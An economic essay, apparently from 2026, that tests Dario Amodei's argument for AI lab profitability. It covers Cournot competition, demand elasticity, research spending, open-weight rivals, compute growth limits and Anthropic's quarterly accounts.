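A firm that supplies one more unit earns p − c on it. But the extra unit also lowers the price by p/(εQ), and the firm loses that amount on each of the Q/n units it was already selling, or p/(nε) in total. It stops expanding when the gain equals the loss, which gives

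(p − c)/p = 1/(nε)

The left-hand side is the gross margin on inference.

| ε | 3 firms | 4 firms | 6 firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 83% | 63% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.67 | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| 1 | 33% | 25% | 17% |
| 2 | 17% | 13% | 8% |

With three firms, the gross margin exceeds a training share of one half only if ε is below two thirds, which means a 10% price rise across the market would reduce use by less than 7%. With four firms, ε has to be below one half. Dylan Patel estimates that Anthropic's training share is 60%, which would require an ε below 0.56 even with three firms, before counting staff costs.

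### How strongly demand responds to price

Most of the evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can buy access to nearly every lab's models and switch between them by changing very little code. *State of AI* (2026) compares models there and finds that those priced 10% lower get only 0.5% to 0.7% more use. That implies an elasticity of about 0.06. The formula would then give three firms an impossible margin of more than 500%. Better models tend to cost more and attract more use, so this comparison probably hides most of the effect of price.

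*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) estimates short-run elasticities just above one, which would give three firms a margin of just under a third. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2026) estimates that the elasticity of a single model version's share with respect to its own price is between 0.69 and about 2. These estimates largely measure customers moving from one model to another. If they measured demand for AI as a whole, all of them would be too high for Amodei's account. But when every lab raises its prices together, customers have fewer alternatives, so ε for the whole market should be lower. A value below two thirds is quite plausible in the short run.

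A low ε is harder to believe over several years. If ε were two thirds, halving the price would raise use by 59% and reduce total spending by about a fifth. Zhang and colleagues find that the price of a given level of capability on OpenRouter fell by about 70% a year, while spending there grew many times over. Much of that growth must have come from better models, since the average price buyers paid for a token fell by only 17% a year. Still, Amodei expects revenue in the trillions, which requires people to find many new uses for AI. If they find them mainly because AI gets cheaper, ε is high, and a Cournot market would have thin margins.

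### Capacity first, prices second

Firms that sell identical products and compete on price can end up with no margin. Joseph Bertrand criticized Cournot on this point in 1883. Suppose customers would take 10 billion units for free and 1 billion fewer for each dollar added to the price, and each unit costs $1 to supply. Two Cournot firms would supply 3 billion units each at a price of $4. But if either could serve the whole market, it would gain by charging $3.99 and taking all the customers. Its rival would then undercut it, and the price would fall to $1.

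Kreps and Scheinkman (1983), in *Quantity Precommitment and Bertrand Competition Yield Cournot Outcomes*, showed that this depends on when firms build their capacity. In their model, two firms choose how much capacity to build, see what the other has built, and then both set prices. Customers go to the cheaper firm first, but neither firm can sell more than its capacity.

If each firm in the example has built capacity for 3 billion units, competing on price still leads to Cournot's outcome, because no firm gains by moving away from $4. A firm that cut its price to $3.99 would earn less, since it has no capacity to serve more customers. If it raised its price to $5, it would sell only 2 billion units, and its revenue would fall from $12 billion to $10 billion. Building capacity for 4 billion units in advance would have lowered the firm's profit from $9 billion to about $8 billion.

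This describes labs well, because they order their compute long before they sell it. Yin and Ng (1997) found a similar outcome for two firms whose products differ. But Kreps and Scheinkman did not offer their model as a description of any real industry, and thought it "witless to argue in the abstract whether Cournot or Bertrand was correct".

For AI, much depends on whether labs can exceed their planned capacity. *Bertrand competition and Cournot outcomes* (Boccard and Wauthy, 2000) extends the model to more firms and lets them produce beyond capacity at an extra cost. Cournot's outcome holds if that extra cost is higher than the Cournot price. In Amodei's one-year example, customers pay $3 for every $1 of compute that serves them. Renting at short notice for twice the usual rate, roughly what SpaceX charges, would cost $2 for the same compute, so a lab could undercut its rivals and still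 profit from the customers it won. The main obstacle is that little compute is available at short notice.

Labs could also take compute from research, which often uses more than half of it. But a lab that has already divided its compute sensibly has little reason to give up research to win a price war. The risk of a price war is greater in a glut, when a lab with idle chips gains from a sale at almost any price. Prices could then fall below the full cost of serving customers, unless labs chose to use the spare chips for training.

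Prices can also stay above cost without any limit on capacity if customers don't regard the models as interchangeable. Amodei told Patel that Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different things, including different kinds of coding. Demirer and colleagues likewise find that no single model dominates across uses. For a firm selling such models, Zhang and colleagues derive a margin of

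1 / (λ(1 − S) + e)

where λ is how strongly a version's share responds to its price, S is the firm's market share, and e is how far customers reduce their own use when the price rises. The three leading developers on OpenRouter have an average share of about 27%. With λ at 2.05, the highest estimate, the margin is 67% if e is zero and 50% if e is 0.5. Amodei's case for positive margins therefore seems to rest more securely on the differences between models than on Cournot.

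### Entry and the cloud

Amodei expects only three or four labs because entry costs so much. Companies such as Facebook owe their position to network effects, he said, whereas AI is more like cloud computing, which has three or perhaps four large providers. A newcomer to cloud computing would have to invest perhaps $100 billion and bet that it could match skills the incumbents had spent years acquiring. Patel added that it would do so "only to decrease the profit". Amodei said cloud services are very undifferentiated but have margins that are not astronomical but not zero, and he expected AI models to differ more.

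The earlier example shows how entry costs limit the number of firms. Demand is the same, and each unit still costs $1 to supply.

| Firms | Price | Gross margin | Gross profit per firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $4.00 | 75% | $9.0 billion |
| 3 | $3.25 | 69% | $5.1 billion |
| 4 | $2.80 | 64% | $3.2 billion |
| 5 | $2.50 | 60% | $2.3 billion |

A high cost of entry protects the incumbents only if it keeps up with the size of the market. If staying at the frontier costs each lab $4 billion a year, three labs make about $1 billion each, and a fourth would leave all four with losses. But if the number of customers quadruples and that cost stays the same, the market has room for eight labs, each with a gross margin of 50% and no profit.

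### How research can absorb the margin

In AI, the cost of staying at the frontier has grown with the market because the labs keep raising it. The economist John Sutton built a theory around this kind of spending in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991). According to Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* (2000), he divided sunk costs, which a firm cannot recover if it leaves the industry, into exogenous and endogenous costs. An exogenous cost is the price of a plant that any firm in the industry needs. Firms choose their endogenous costs, such as advertising or research, and can raise them to win customers from one another.

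When sunk costs are exogenous, meaning firms don't choose them, a growing market lets more firms enter. When sunk costs are endogenous, as when firms compete by spending more on research, firms may respond to a larger market by raising their budgets, which keeps newcomers out. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, tested this across industries. They found that minimum concentration was higher where sunk costs were endogenous, and fell more slowly as markets grew.

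If the market in the example quadruples and each lab quadruples its research budget to $16 billion, there is still room for only three labs. Each has a gross profit of about $20 billion and keeps $4 billion after research. But the Cournot formula doesn't rule out research budgets of $20 billion, which would leave three labs with gross margins of 69% and almost no profit. *Sunk costs, market structure, and growth* (Peretto, 1996) models an economy in which this happens. Research is part of each firm's fixed costs and determines how many firms survive, and the survivors make no profit.

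Amodei acknowledged that labs would raise their research budgets, but his argument from Cournot sets no limit on the increase. Sutton's later book on technology uses a relevant ratio, which Vahaly's review describes as what a new entrant could earn relative to what existing firms currently spend on research. Where that ratio is high, a firm can profit by outspending the leaders, so the leaders cannot safely keep their research budgets small.

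In a simple model, the share of gross profit that labs keep after paying for research depends on how many labs compete and how strongly sales respond to research spending. The model has n equal labs competing for a fixed amount of gross profit, and each sets its research budget to maximise its own profit. A lab that spends twice as much on research as another sells 2^γ times as much, so a higher γ means that sales respond more strongly. Together, the labs spend a fraction γ(n − 1)/n of their combined gross profit on research, which is 2γ/3 for three labs.

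| γ | Sales advantage from twice the research | Research as a share of gross profit, 3 labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 33% |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 50% |
| 1 | 2 times | 67% |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times | 100% |

Amodei's one-year model has $100 billion of gross profit and $50 billion of training costs, which corresponds to a γ of 0.75. At a γ of 1.5, the same labs would spend their entire gross profit on research. With more labs, this would happen at a lower γ, such as 1.33 for four labs.

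Data from OpenRouter allow a rough estimate of γ. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a lead of one standard deviation in capability, about a year of progress at the frontier, multiplies a version's share by about fifteen. A two-month lead would then give the 1.7-fold advantage in Amodei's case, and a lead of a little over four months would give the 2.8-fold advantage that uses up the whole margin. If compute triples every year, doubling it is equivalent to seven to eight months of compute growth. So if compute accounts for about 30% of progress, labs spend half their gross profit on research, and if it accounts for about 60%, they spend all of it. But buyers on OpenRouter are unusually willing to switch, so the true γ is probably lower.

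The same data suggest that labs do compete mainly through research. A frontier version loses half its revenue share within twelve weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rivals account for about four fifths of that loss, and price changes for almost none. Cloud providers depreciate their servers over five or six years, and Zhang and colleagues calculate that model versions lose value about ten times as fast. The cloud comparison makes a market of three or four labs plausible, but it is weak evidence that they will keep any profit after paying for research.

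### Shares and switching in 2026

On OpenRouter, the big closed labs look much stronger when measured by spending than by tokens. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI fell from 62% of tokens in January 2026 to 23% in July, although their volume nearly tripled. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) puts open-weight models at only about 15% of spending in April, roughly a third of their share of tokens, and finds that spending was becoming more concentrated among developers.

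Zhang and colleagues count three developers with more than 5% of paid revenue in the spring of 2026, which matches Amodei's prediction. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) instead describes a market moving from the equivalent of about two equal firms to about five, but it estimates market shares without sales data. OpenRouter also leaves out ChatGPT and other consumer products, and contracts that large companies negotiate directly.

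Customers who can switch do so quickly. A new frontier model typically becomes one of an application's ten most-used models within a week of reaching OpenRouter, according to Zhang and colleagues. They estimate that a developer who stopped releasing models would lose half its share in about four months, twice as long as Patel's two months. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

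Other customers have more to lose by switching. Taboga lists the coding tools they have built into their systems, their chat histories, and the tests they have tuned to one model's behaviour. Banks, hospitals and public bodies also need a supplier that will accept legal liability, which they don't get with downloaded weights. Demirer and colleagues find that most firms concentrate their use on a single model, even though more of them now try several. This loyalty protects a lab's revenue for a while, but it is hard to say for how long.

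### Open-weight models

Open-weight models threaten Amodei's account because anyone with enough chips can run them, so more than three or four firms can sell the same model. Demirer and colleagues, in the 2026 version of their paper, put the price of such models about 90% below that of comparable closed ones. The gap in quality has also narrowed. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, ranked third on a broad index of capability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol and roughly level with Claude Opus 4.8.

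Taboga compares the models at that point on price, speed and the total cost of running the index's tests.

| Model | Weights | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of running the tests | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Open | $1.40 / $4.40 | $712 | 177 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | $3 / $15 | $2,437 | 33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $5 / $30 | $3,443 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $5 / $25 | $3,753 | 58 |
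| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $10 / $50 | $5,631 | 73 |

Kimi K3 costs 40% less than Opus per token, but it writes more tokens to finish the same work, so it saved only 35% on the tests. It was also the slowest model in the comparison. Moonshot soon had to pause new subscriptions because it could not meet demand, which is the sort of barrier Amodei had in mind. Investors seemed to think other Chinese labs were most at risk. Shares in Zhipu, which makes GLM, fell 35% over two days, while futures tied to Anthropic's value fell about 2%. Other news was moving markets at the time, so these figures are only suggestive.

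An open-weight model can lower a closed lab's prices even if no customer switches. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that releasing such a model gives every buyer a credible alternative, which limits what the closed lab can charge. The limit is sensitive to small differences in reliability. Rolfes calculates the cost of a completed task by adding $17 of staff time for each failed attempt, and assumes that Opus succeeds 90% of the time. If Kimi K3 succeeded 88% of the time and used as many tokens as Opus, Opus would be cheaper up to a price of about $31 per million output tokens, with its other prices rising in proportion. If Kimi K3 also succeeded 90% of the time, the limit would be $15.

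At Rolfes's serving cost of $7, Opus would then have a gross margin of 53% instead of 72%, too low to cover a 60% training share. An equally reliable model at GLM-5.2's prices would push the price limit below the cost of serving Opus. These success rates are assumptions, but they illustrate how a lab's whole profit could depend on a two-percentage-point lead. The lead is worth most where mistakes are expensive. Customers have little reason to pay extra for it in drafting or internal searches, where a failure costs almost nothing.

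### Copying a model from its outputs

The cost of entry protects incumbents less if followers can avoid much of it. One way to do so is distillation, in which a lab trains its own model on a better model's answers. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect some 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of these to Moonshot, largely on coding and the use of software tools, where Moonshot's Kimi K3 later did especially well. Taboga notes that Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied using such data for Kimi K3.

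Distillation has limits, especially on long tasks. If a copy has a 1% chance of departing from the original's path at each step, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 steps. It is then in a situation that the original's answers may never have covered, and it has not learned how to recover. Labs also hide or summarise their models' reasoning, which would be the most useful material to copy. But a follower can put pressure on prices even with an imperfect copy, and Taboga considers it an open question how long the incumbents' advantage will last.

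### When AI can build AI

Amodei raised one exception. If AI models could make new models on their own, he said, the ability to build them could spread throughout the economy. He thought this would turn every industry's products into commodities at once, not just AI, leaving "no moat around anything at all". He said this would come well after the arrival of a country of geniuses, and wondered whether it might be a good outcome.

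Patel thought AI might lose its protection from competition sooner than other industries, because AI research depends especially heavily on raw intelligence, which would become abundant, and because very few technologies spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. Amodei replied that coding was moving fast but other parts of AI research were not. He expected the rest of the economy to speed up to about the same pace once models were building their successors.

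That reply does not really answer the point about order. Patents and clinical trials would still protect a drug company when anyone could ask a model to design a better model. Existing AI labs would still have a large advantage in chips, which even a newcomer with unlimited research talent would need to test its ideas, train a model and serve it. If compute stayed scarce while expertise became easy to get, companies that had already secured chips could still make a profit, but more of it would come from owning or renting those chips on good terms than from knowing how to build the best model.

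## What happens when training costs stop multiplying

Amodei's account of profit depends on training budgets eventually growing more slowly. A lab's annual profit is (k − g)C, so the lab makes money once the next model costs less than k times as much as the current one.

The table below shows a lab whose training budget triples, then doubles, then grows by 50%, then by 20%. Amounts are in billions of dollars.

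| Year | Current model's cost | Next model's cost | g | Result if k stays at 3 | Result if k falls with g |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 60 | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| 3 | 60 | 90 | 1.5 | 90 | 0 |
| 4 | 90 | 108 | 1.2 | 162 | 0 |

If k stays at 3, the lab goes from breaking even to keeping 60% of what its current model earns after inference costs. If competition pushes k down as fast as g falls, the lab never makes a profit. Slower growth in training costs therefore produces a profit only if the return on each model falls more slowly than that growth does.

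Amodei expects training costs to stop multiplying around the time labs have a country of geniuses. He told Patel that labs would still be improving their algorithms, but "spending roughly the same amount to train the next model" as the current one. He acknowledged that training costs might still be rising a little.

### How long compute can triple

Amodei expects training costs to stop multiplying because they cannot keep growing faster than the economy that pays for them. Compute is tripling each year, while he thinks AI might raise economic growth to 10–20% a year. "At some point you run out of money in the economy," he said. Patel replied that the economy would grow too, and that there would be data centres in space.

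Amodei had already guessed that the whole industry was building 10 to 15 gigawatts of compute in 2026 and would build 30 to 40 in 2027, perhaps 100 in 2028 and perhaps 300 in 2029. Each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. The table continues this yearly tripling after 2029 and compares the cost with world output, now roughly $120 trillion a year.

| Year | Gigawatts built | Yearly cost ($tn) | World output at 10% growth ($tn) | World output at 20% growth ($tn) |
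|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10–15 | 0.1–0.2 | 120 | 120 |
| 2027 | 30–40 | 0.3–0.6 | 132 | 144 |
| 2028 | 100 | 1–1.5 | 145 | 173 |
| 2029 | 300 | 3–4.5 | 160 | 207 |
| 2030 | 900 | 9–14 | 176 | 249 |
| 2031 | 2,700 | 27–41 | 193 | 299 |
| 2032 | 8,100 | 81–122 | 213 | 358 |
| 2033 | 24,300 | 243–365 | 234 | 430 |
| 2034 | 72,900 | 729–1,094 | 257 | 516 |

The cost passes world output in 2033 if the economy grows 10% a year, and only a year later if it grows an unprecedented 20%. This cost covers only the capacity built in each year. Including earlier data centres that are still running raises it by about half, which brings the date forward by four or five months.

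The tripling would have to end earlier than that, because by 2031 the data centres would need more electricity than the whole world now generates, about 3,500 gigawatts on average. Amodei's conclusion that compute cannot keep tripling is hard to dispute, although by this arithmetic the losses could continue for several more years first.

Recent growth has been slower than Amodei assumed. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Newer chips also do more computing per watt, so the gigawatts needed to run them must be growing more slowly. If computing per watt rises 50% a year, gigawatts grow about 1.7-fold a year, and the industry would build around 60 gigawatts in 2029 instead of 300. The cost would then not reach world economic output until the 2040s.

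Forecasts of capital spending also imply slower growth. In August, Dylan Patel told Dwarkesh Patel that the industry was spending a little over $1 trillion on data centres and equipment in 2026 and would spend more than $2 trillion in 2028. Spending would roughly double over a period in which Amodei's figure for gigawatts grows about eightfold.

A lab can still grow faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its compute. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI and Anthropic were getting about a third of the compute coming online in 2026. They could therefore triple their share once, and then grow only as fast as the industry.

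### Whether revenue can keep pace

The size of the economy limits revenue as well as costs. In the slowest case Amodei found plausible, the industry's revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028. The country of geniuses arrives that year, and revenue grows to trillions by 2030. He suspected it would happen sooner.

The slow case does not fit Amodei's gigawatt figures. By 2028 the industry would be paying $1.4 trillion to $2.3 trillion a year for everything built since the start of 2026. If labs rented a third of that, their bill would be about $470 billion to $775 billion. With revenue of $300 billion, they would lose at least $170 billion before paying any staff. Amodei gave the figures to show that the industry was already building as much as Patel thought it should, and he may not have meant that labs should buy that much if revenue came slowly. But labs would have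 to order much of the 2028 capacity before they knew how quickly revenue would come.

In the fast case, revenue in the trillions before 2030 would be roughly enough, and just in time, to pay for a third of the 2029 bill, which is about $1.5 trillion to $2.3 trillion. To also make the profit in Amodei's one-year model, in which revenue is 1.5 times the compute bill, labs would need revenue of $2.2 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

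Revenue of $2 trillion would be about 4% of the world's annual wages, which Patel put at $50 trillion. AI could plausibly do that much of the world's work, but for labs to earn that revenue, companies would have to reorganise quickly to use AI, and labs would have to keep enough of the value it creates. If revenue reached $2 trillion in 2029 and kept tripling each year, it would exceed today's global wage bill in 2032.

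Profit therefore depends on whether revenue or training costs stop growing quickly first. A lab with $300 billion of revenue, a gross margin of two thirds and a $150 billion training budget makes a profit of $50 billion. If it has already ordered enough compute to triple its training the next year, and its revenue grows by only half, it will have $300 billion after inference costs and $450 billion of training to pay for. If revenue growth slows one year before training growth does, the lab's profit becomes a $150 billion loss.

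Anthropic's revenue has so far grown faster than the company forecast. Its earlier projections to investors put 2028 revenue at $70 billion, with $17 billion in cash flow, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026). By the third quarter of 2026, sales were already running at about $68 billion a year. Anthropic alone would pass $1 trillion a year in early 2029 if sales tripled every year from there, or in the middle of 2030 if they doubled.

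### Patel's objection about progress without end

Patel then granted that training costs would level off and asked what would happen to margins. He said a lab can charge more than its costs only because its model is better than the alternatives, so it makes money only while it keeps improving. He concluded that "this model requires there never to be a steady state."

The objection is clearest for a follower that stays a fixed time behind the leaders. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the best models have been gaining 14 points a year on an index that combines many benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are four months behind, which at that rate is a gap of just under 5 points. If the leaders' progress halved, a four-month lag would be a gap of about 2 points. If it stopped, the follower would catch up after four months, and customers would have little reason to pay extra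 for the leading models.

Leads are longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where open-weight models trail by six to seven months. But capability eventually becomes very cheap in every field. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that pattern continued after the frontier stopped moving, many customers would soon no longer need a lab.

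Amodei answered "I don't think that's true" and turned to his points about high entry costs and the differences between models, which could keep margins above zero without rapid progress.

They do not explain why those margins would cover the cost of training. Part of the cost of entering the AI industry is catching up with the leaders, which costs less if the leaders stop improving. Amodei's own account of an industry with level spending also assumes that algorithms keep improving, so models become more capable without larger budgets. To that extent, he had already conceded that labs need progress, though not that they need ever-larger budgets to achieve it.

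Progress could continue for a long time on a flat budget. The essay *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress. If labs kept only that part, the frontier would still gain 8 to 11 points a year, and a four-month lead would be worth about 3 or 4 points instead of 5. This is probably too optimistic, because finding better algorithms takes experiments, which need compute. However, AI that does research could speed up progress.

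Progress also doesn't have to last forever for a lab to be worth a great deal. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a constant profit that lasts 20 years is worth 85% as much as one that never ends, and a profit that lasts 10 years is worth 61% as much.

Amodei could have given a better answer by pointing out that labs would no longer have to pay for training if progress ended. A lab with a 60% gross margin that uses half its compute for training keeps 20 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying for compute. A lab that did no training would keep the same 20 cents with a gross margin of only 20%. Product differences and customers' reluctance to switch might well support a margin of that size. The danger for labs is progress that is too slow to stop followers from catching up but still fast enough that no lab dares to stop training.

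### How fast training costs are rising

Training costs showed no sign of levelling off in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in all of 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which was more than in the first half of the year. If it spends as much in the fourth quarter, its total for 2026 will be about $29 billion, nearly four times its 2025 total.

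These totals include the cost of serving customers. If training was 60% of the 2026 total, as Dylan Patel estimates, it cost about $17 billion. Epoch AI's figure for 2025 was $4.1 billion, which gives a g of about 4.

On the same assumptions, Anthropic's revenue for 2026 would be about $50 billion, with about $39 billion left after inference, more than nine times what it spent on training the year before. This comparison overstates k, because most of the revenue came from models released in the previous six months, and some of the spending on those models occurred in 2026. But revenue exceeded compute costs whatever lag one assumes between training and revenue. For at least one year, Anthropic covered its compute costs without training costs levelling off, because revenue grew about elevenfold while training spending grew about fourfold.

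That gap cannot last and may already be closing. Between the second and third quarters, Anthropic's compute spending rose almost 80% while its revenue rose 47%.

The cost of individual training runs is growing more slowly than total spending. In *Old/New*, Poleg uses Epoch AI's estimates to track the cost of the most expensive run to date, which rose roughly tenfold between GPT-4 in 2023 and July 2026, or about twofold a year, and is now in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The estimates cover chips and energy for the run itself, but not the experiments leading up to it.

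Labs may also slow down for reasons unrelated to money. In an essay at the end of November, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, describes the essay as a follow-up to his September call for slower AI development. According to the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights.

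Such a delay postpones spending but does not reduce it much. An agreement among labs could reduce it more, because each lab trains largely to keep up with the others. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that labs adopt common limits on pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text, until they can better understand and monitor their models. But Patel's objection applies here too. Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, so a long pause would use up the lead that supports their prices.

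### Whether better algorithms reduce the bill

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he thinks compute is no longer a sufficient guide to what a model can do.

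A training run of that size, 10^26 operations, costs only about $110 million. A recent Nvidia chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second in training, so the run takes about 28 million chip-hours, at $4 each. Ten such models would cost $1.1 billion, or about 6% of the $17 billion that Anthropic may have spent on training in 2026.

The largest models probably cost more. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), notes that "most" doesn't rule out Mythos and Fable having exceeded 10^26 operations. Dylan Patel's figures have Mythos training for two months on less than 200 megawatts, which implies at most about 4 × 10^26 operations and $470 million. Nesov guesses that the delayed model will take about 1.5 × 10^27, which would cost about $1.7 billion at the same rate. This guess may be high, because he overestimated earlier Claude models and has since halved his guess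 for the chips behind one generation of Opus. If it is right, the cost of the largest training runs is still multiplying.

So Kaplan's figures do not mean that Anthropic's training bill is falling. The company's total spending rose about fourfold in the year when most of its models stayed below 10^26 operations. Most of the money must have gone to experiments, data, the largest models and unreleased work. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

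This result follows from the earlier model of log returns. Suppose better algorithms make each dollar of training as effective as A dollars were before. The value of training is then V ln(A·tC), which equals V ln A + V ln(tC). Raising A increases the total value but doesn't change the value of one more dollar of training, which remains V/(tC). The lab should therefore spend the same amount as before and get the whole improvement as extra capability. A threefold gain in efficiency gives it the same progress as a threefold increase in its training budget.

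Spending would fall if labs were aiming at a fixed level of capability, since they could reach it with a third of the compute. It would rise if better models made further improvements more valuable, as labs hope AI that does AI research will. Anthropic's 2026 budget looks much more like the second case.

Some recent gains have come from reinforcement learning rather than larger pre-training runs. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index, while pre-training loss barely changed. Kaplan warns that a limit on pre-training alone could push labs to do more reinforcement learning, in which case spending would shift rather than level off.

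Costs could also move from training to inference. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make good use of longer outputs, which customers or labs must pay for every time. In that case g could fall, but k could fall too because each model would cost more to run. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees with much of this but objects that the data are limited and that the cost of reaching any given capability falls quickly.

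More efficient algorithms also help followers. For *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient over the period, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient, for a combined gain of about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a follower could match a $10 billion model three years later for about $1.5 billion.

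Their runs were about ten million times smaller than a run of 10^26 operations, so the rate at the frontier may be quite different. But every improvement they measured was available to anyone. If a leader's spending levels off while public methods keep improving, the cost of matching its current model keeps falling, and the leader has to find improvements its rivals cannot copy. Hundreds of companies could afford a $110 million training run, but far fewer could pay for the research Anthropic used to decide what to train.

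## What Anthropic's and OpenAI's accounts show

Anthropic made its first operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and returned to a loss in the third. The prospectus it filed on 26 October covered results only up to June, and an amendment a week later added the third quarter. Rijo (2026) gives the main figures from both versions in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* and notes that the 2026 results are unaudited.

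| 2026, $bn | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per $1 of compute | All other costs | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 4.73 | 3.39 | 1.40 | 3.01 | −1.67 |
| Second quarter | 11.56 | 5.56 | 2.08 | 5.03 | 0.97 |
| Third quarter | 16.96 | 9.86 | 1.72 | 7.66 | −0.57 |
| Nine months | 33.24 | 18.81 | 1.77 | 15.69 | −1.26 |

Anthropic lost $693 million on operations in the first half but made $974 million in the second quarter, so it must have lost about $1.67 billion in the first. Its compute bill was $8.945 billion for the half-year, including about $5.56 billion in the second quarter, which leaves about $3.4 billion for the first.

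According to Tully's account of the prospectus, Anthropic earned 69 cents for each dollar it spent on compute in the last quarter of 2025. Two quarters later, it earned three times as much.

### Four results for the same six months

For the first half of 2026, Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion, an operating loss of $693 million, adjusted operating income of $1.62 billion and $3.9 billion of cash from operations. The table shows the costs added back to get from net loss to cash from operations, for both the first half and the third quarter. There are some small differences due to rounding.

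| $bn | First half | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Net loss | −80.7 | −23.3 |
| Revaluation of convertible notes and similar financing | +72.4 | +21.9 |
| Other financing items and tax | +7.7 | +0.8 |
| Operating loss | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Staff pay in shares and non-cash donations | +2.3 | +3.1 |
| Adjusted operating income | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| Depreciation, interest and timing of payments | +2.3 | +0.2 |
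| Cash from operations | 3.9 | 2.7 |

The revaluation is large because investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February and $965 billion in May, which greatly increased the value of notes that could become shares. Mowshowitz considers the notes effectively converted already. Once they are actually shares, Anthropic will no longer have to revalue them. The other $7.7 billion is harder to explain from the published summaries, but it lies outside the operating result, so it isn't a cost of making or selling AI.

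Anthropic's cash from operations exceeded its adjusted income by $2.3 billion in the first half. A company's cash can exceed its profit when customers pay before they use a service, or when the company pays suppliers late. Anthropic spent only $482 million on buildings and equipment in those six months because it rents nearly all its compute. It now plans to lease or buy more of its own chips. If it buys them, the spending will count as capital spending, which cash from operations excludes, so that figure will make the business look better than it is by a wider margin than today.

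In the third quarter, the adjusted operating margin was 15% and the unadjusted one was −3%. The $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations accounts for about 12 points of that gap, and pay in shares for most of the rest.

The adjusted margin had been 19% in the second quarter, so by that measure the business became less profitable in the third. Counting stock-based pay as a cost but excluding the donation charge puts the third-quarter margin at about 8%, the same as the unadjusted margin in the second quarter. Stock-based pay took up a smaller share of revenue in the third quarter, which offset the higher cost of compute. If the second quarter also included some donation charges, its margin on this basis was slightly above 8%.

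### Strong demand, then expensive compute

Amodei's claim that labs make a profit when they underestimate demand fits Anthropic's second quarter fairly well. Anthropic capped customers' use at busy hours in the spring, and PYMNTS reported that in May he told a developer conference that revenue growth had become "too hard to handle". From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose by $6.8 billion and compute spending rose by $2.2 billion. Each extra dollar of compute came with about $3.15 of extra revenue, compared with $3 for each dollar of compute used for customers in his one-year model.

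Anthropic's profit was smaller than Amodei's model implies. In that model, compute is fixed in advance, so every extra dollar of sales should become profit. Anthropic kept 39 cents of each extra dollar, because it added compute during the quarter and its other costs rose by $2 billion.

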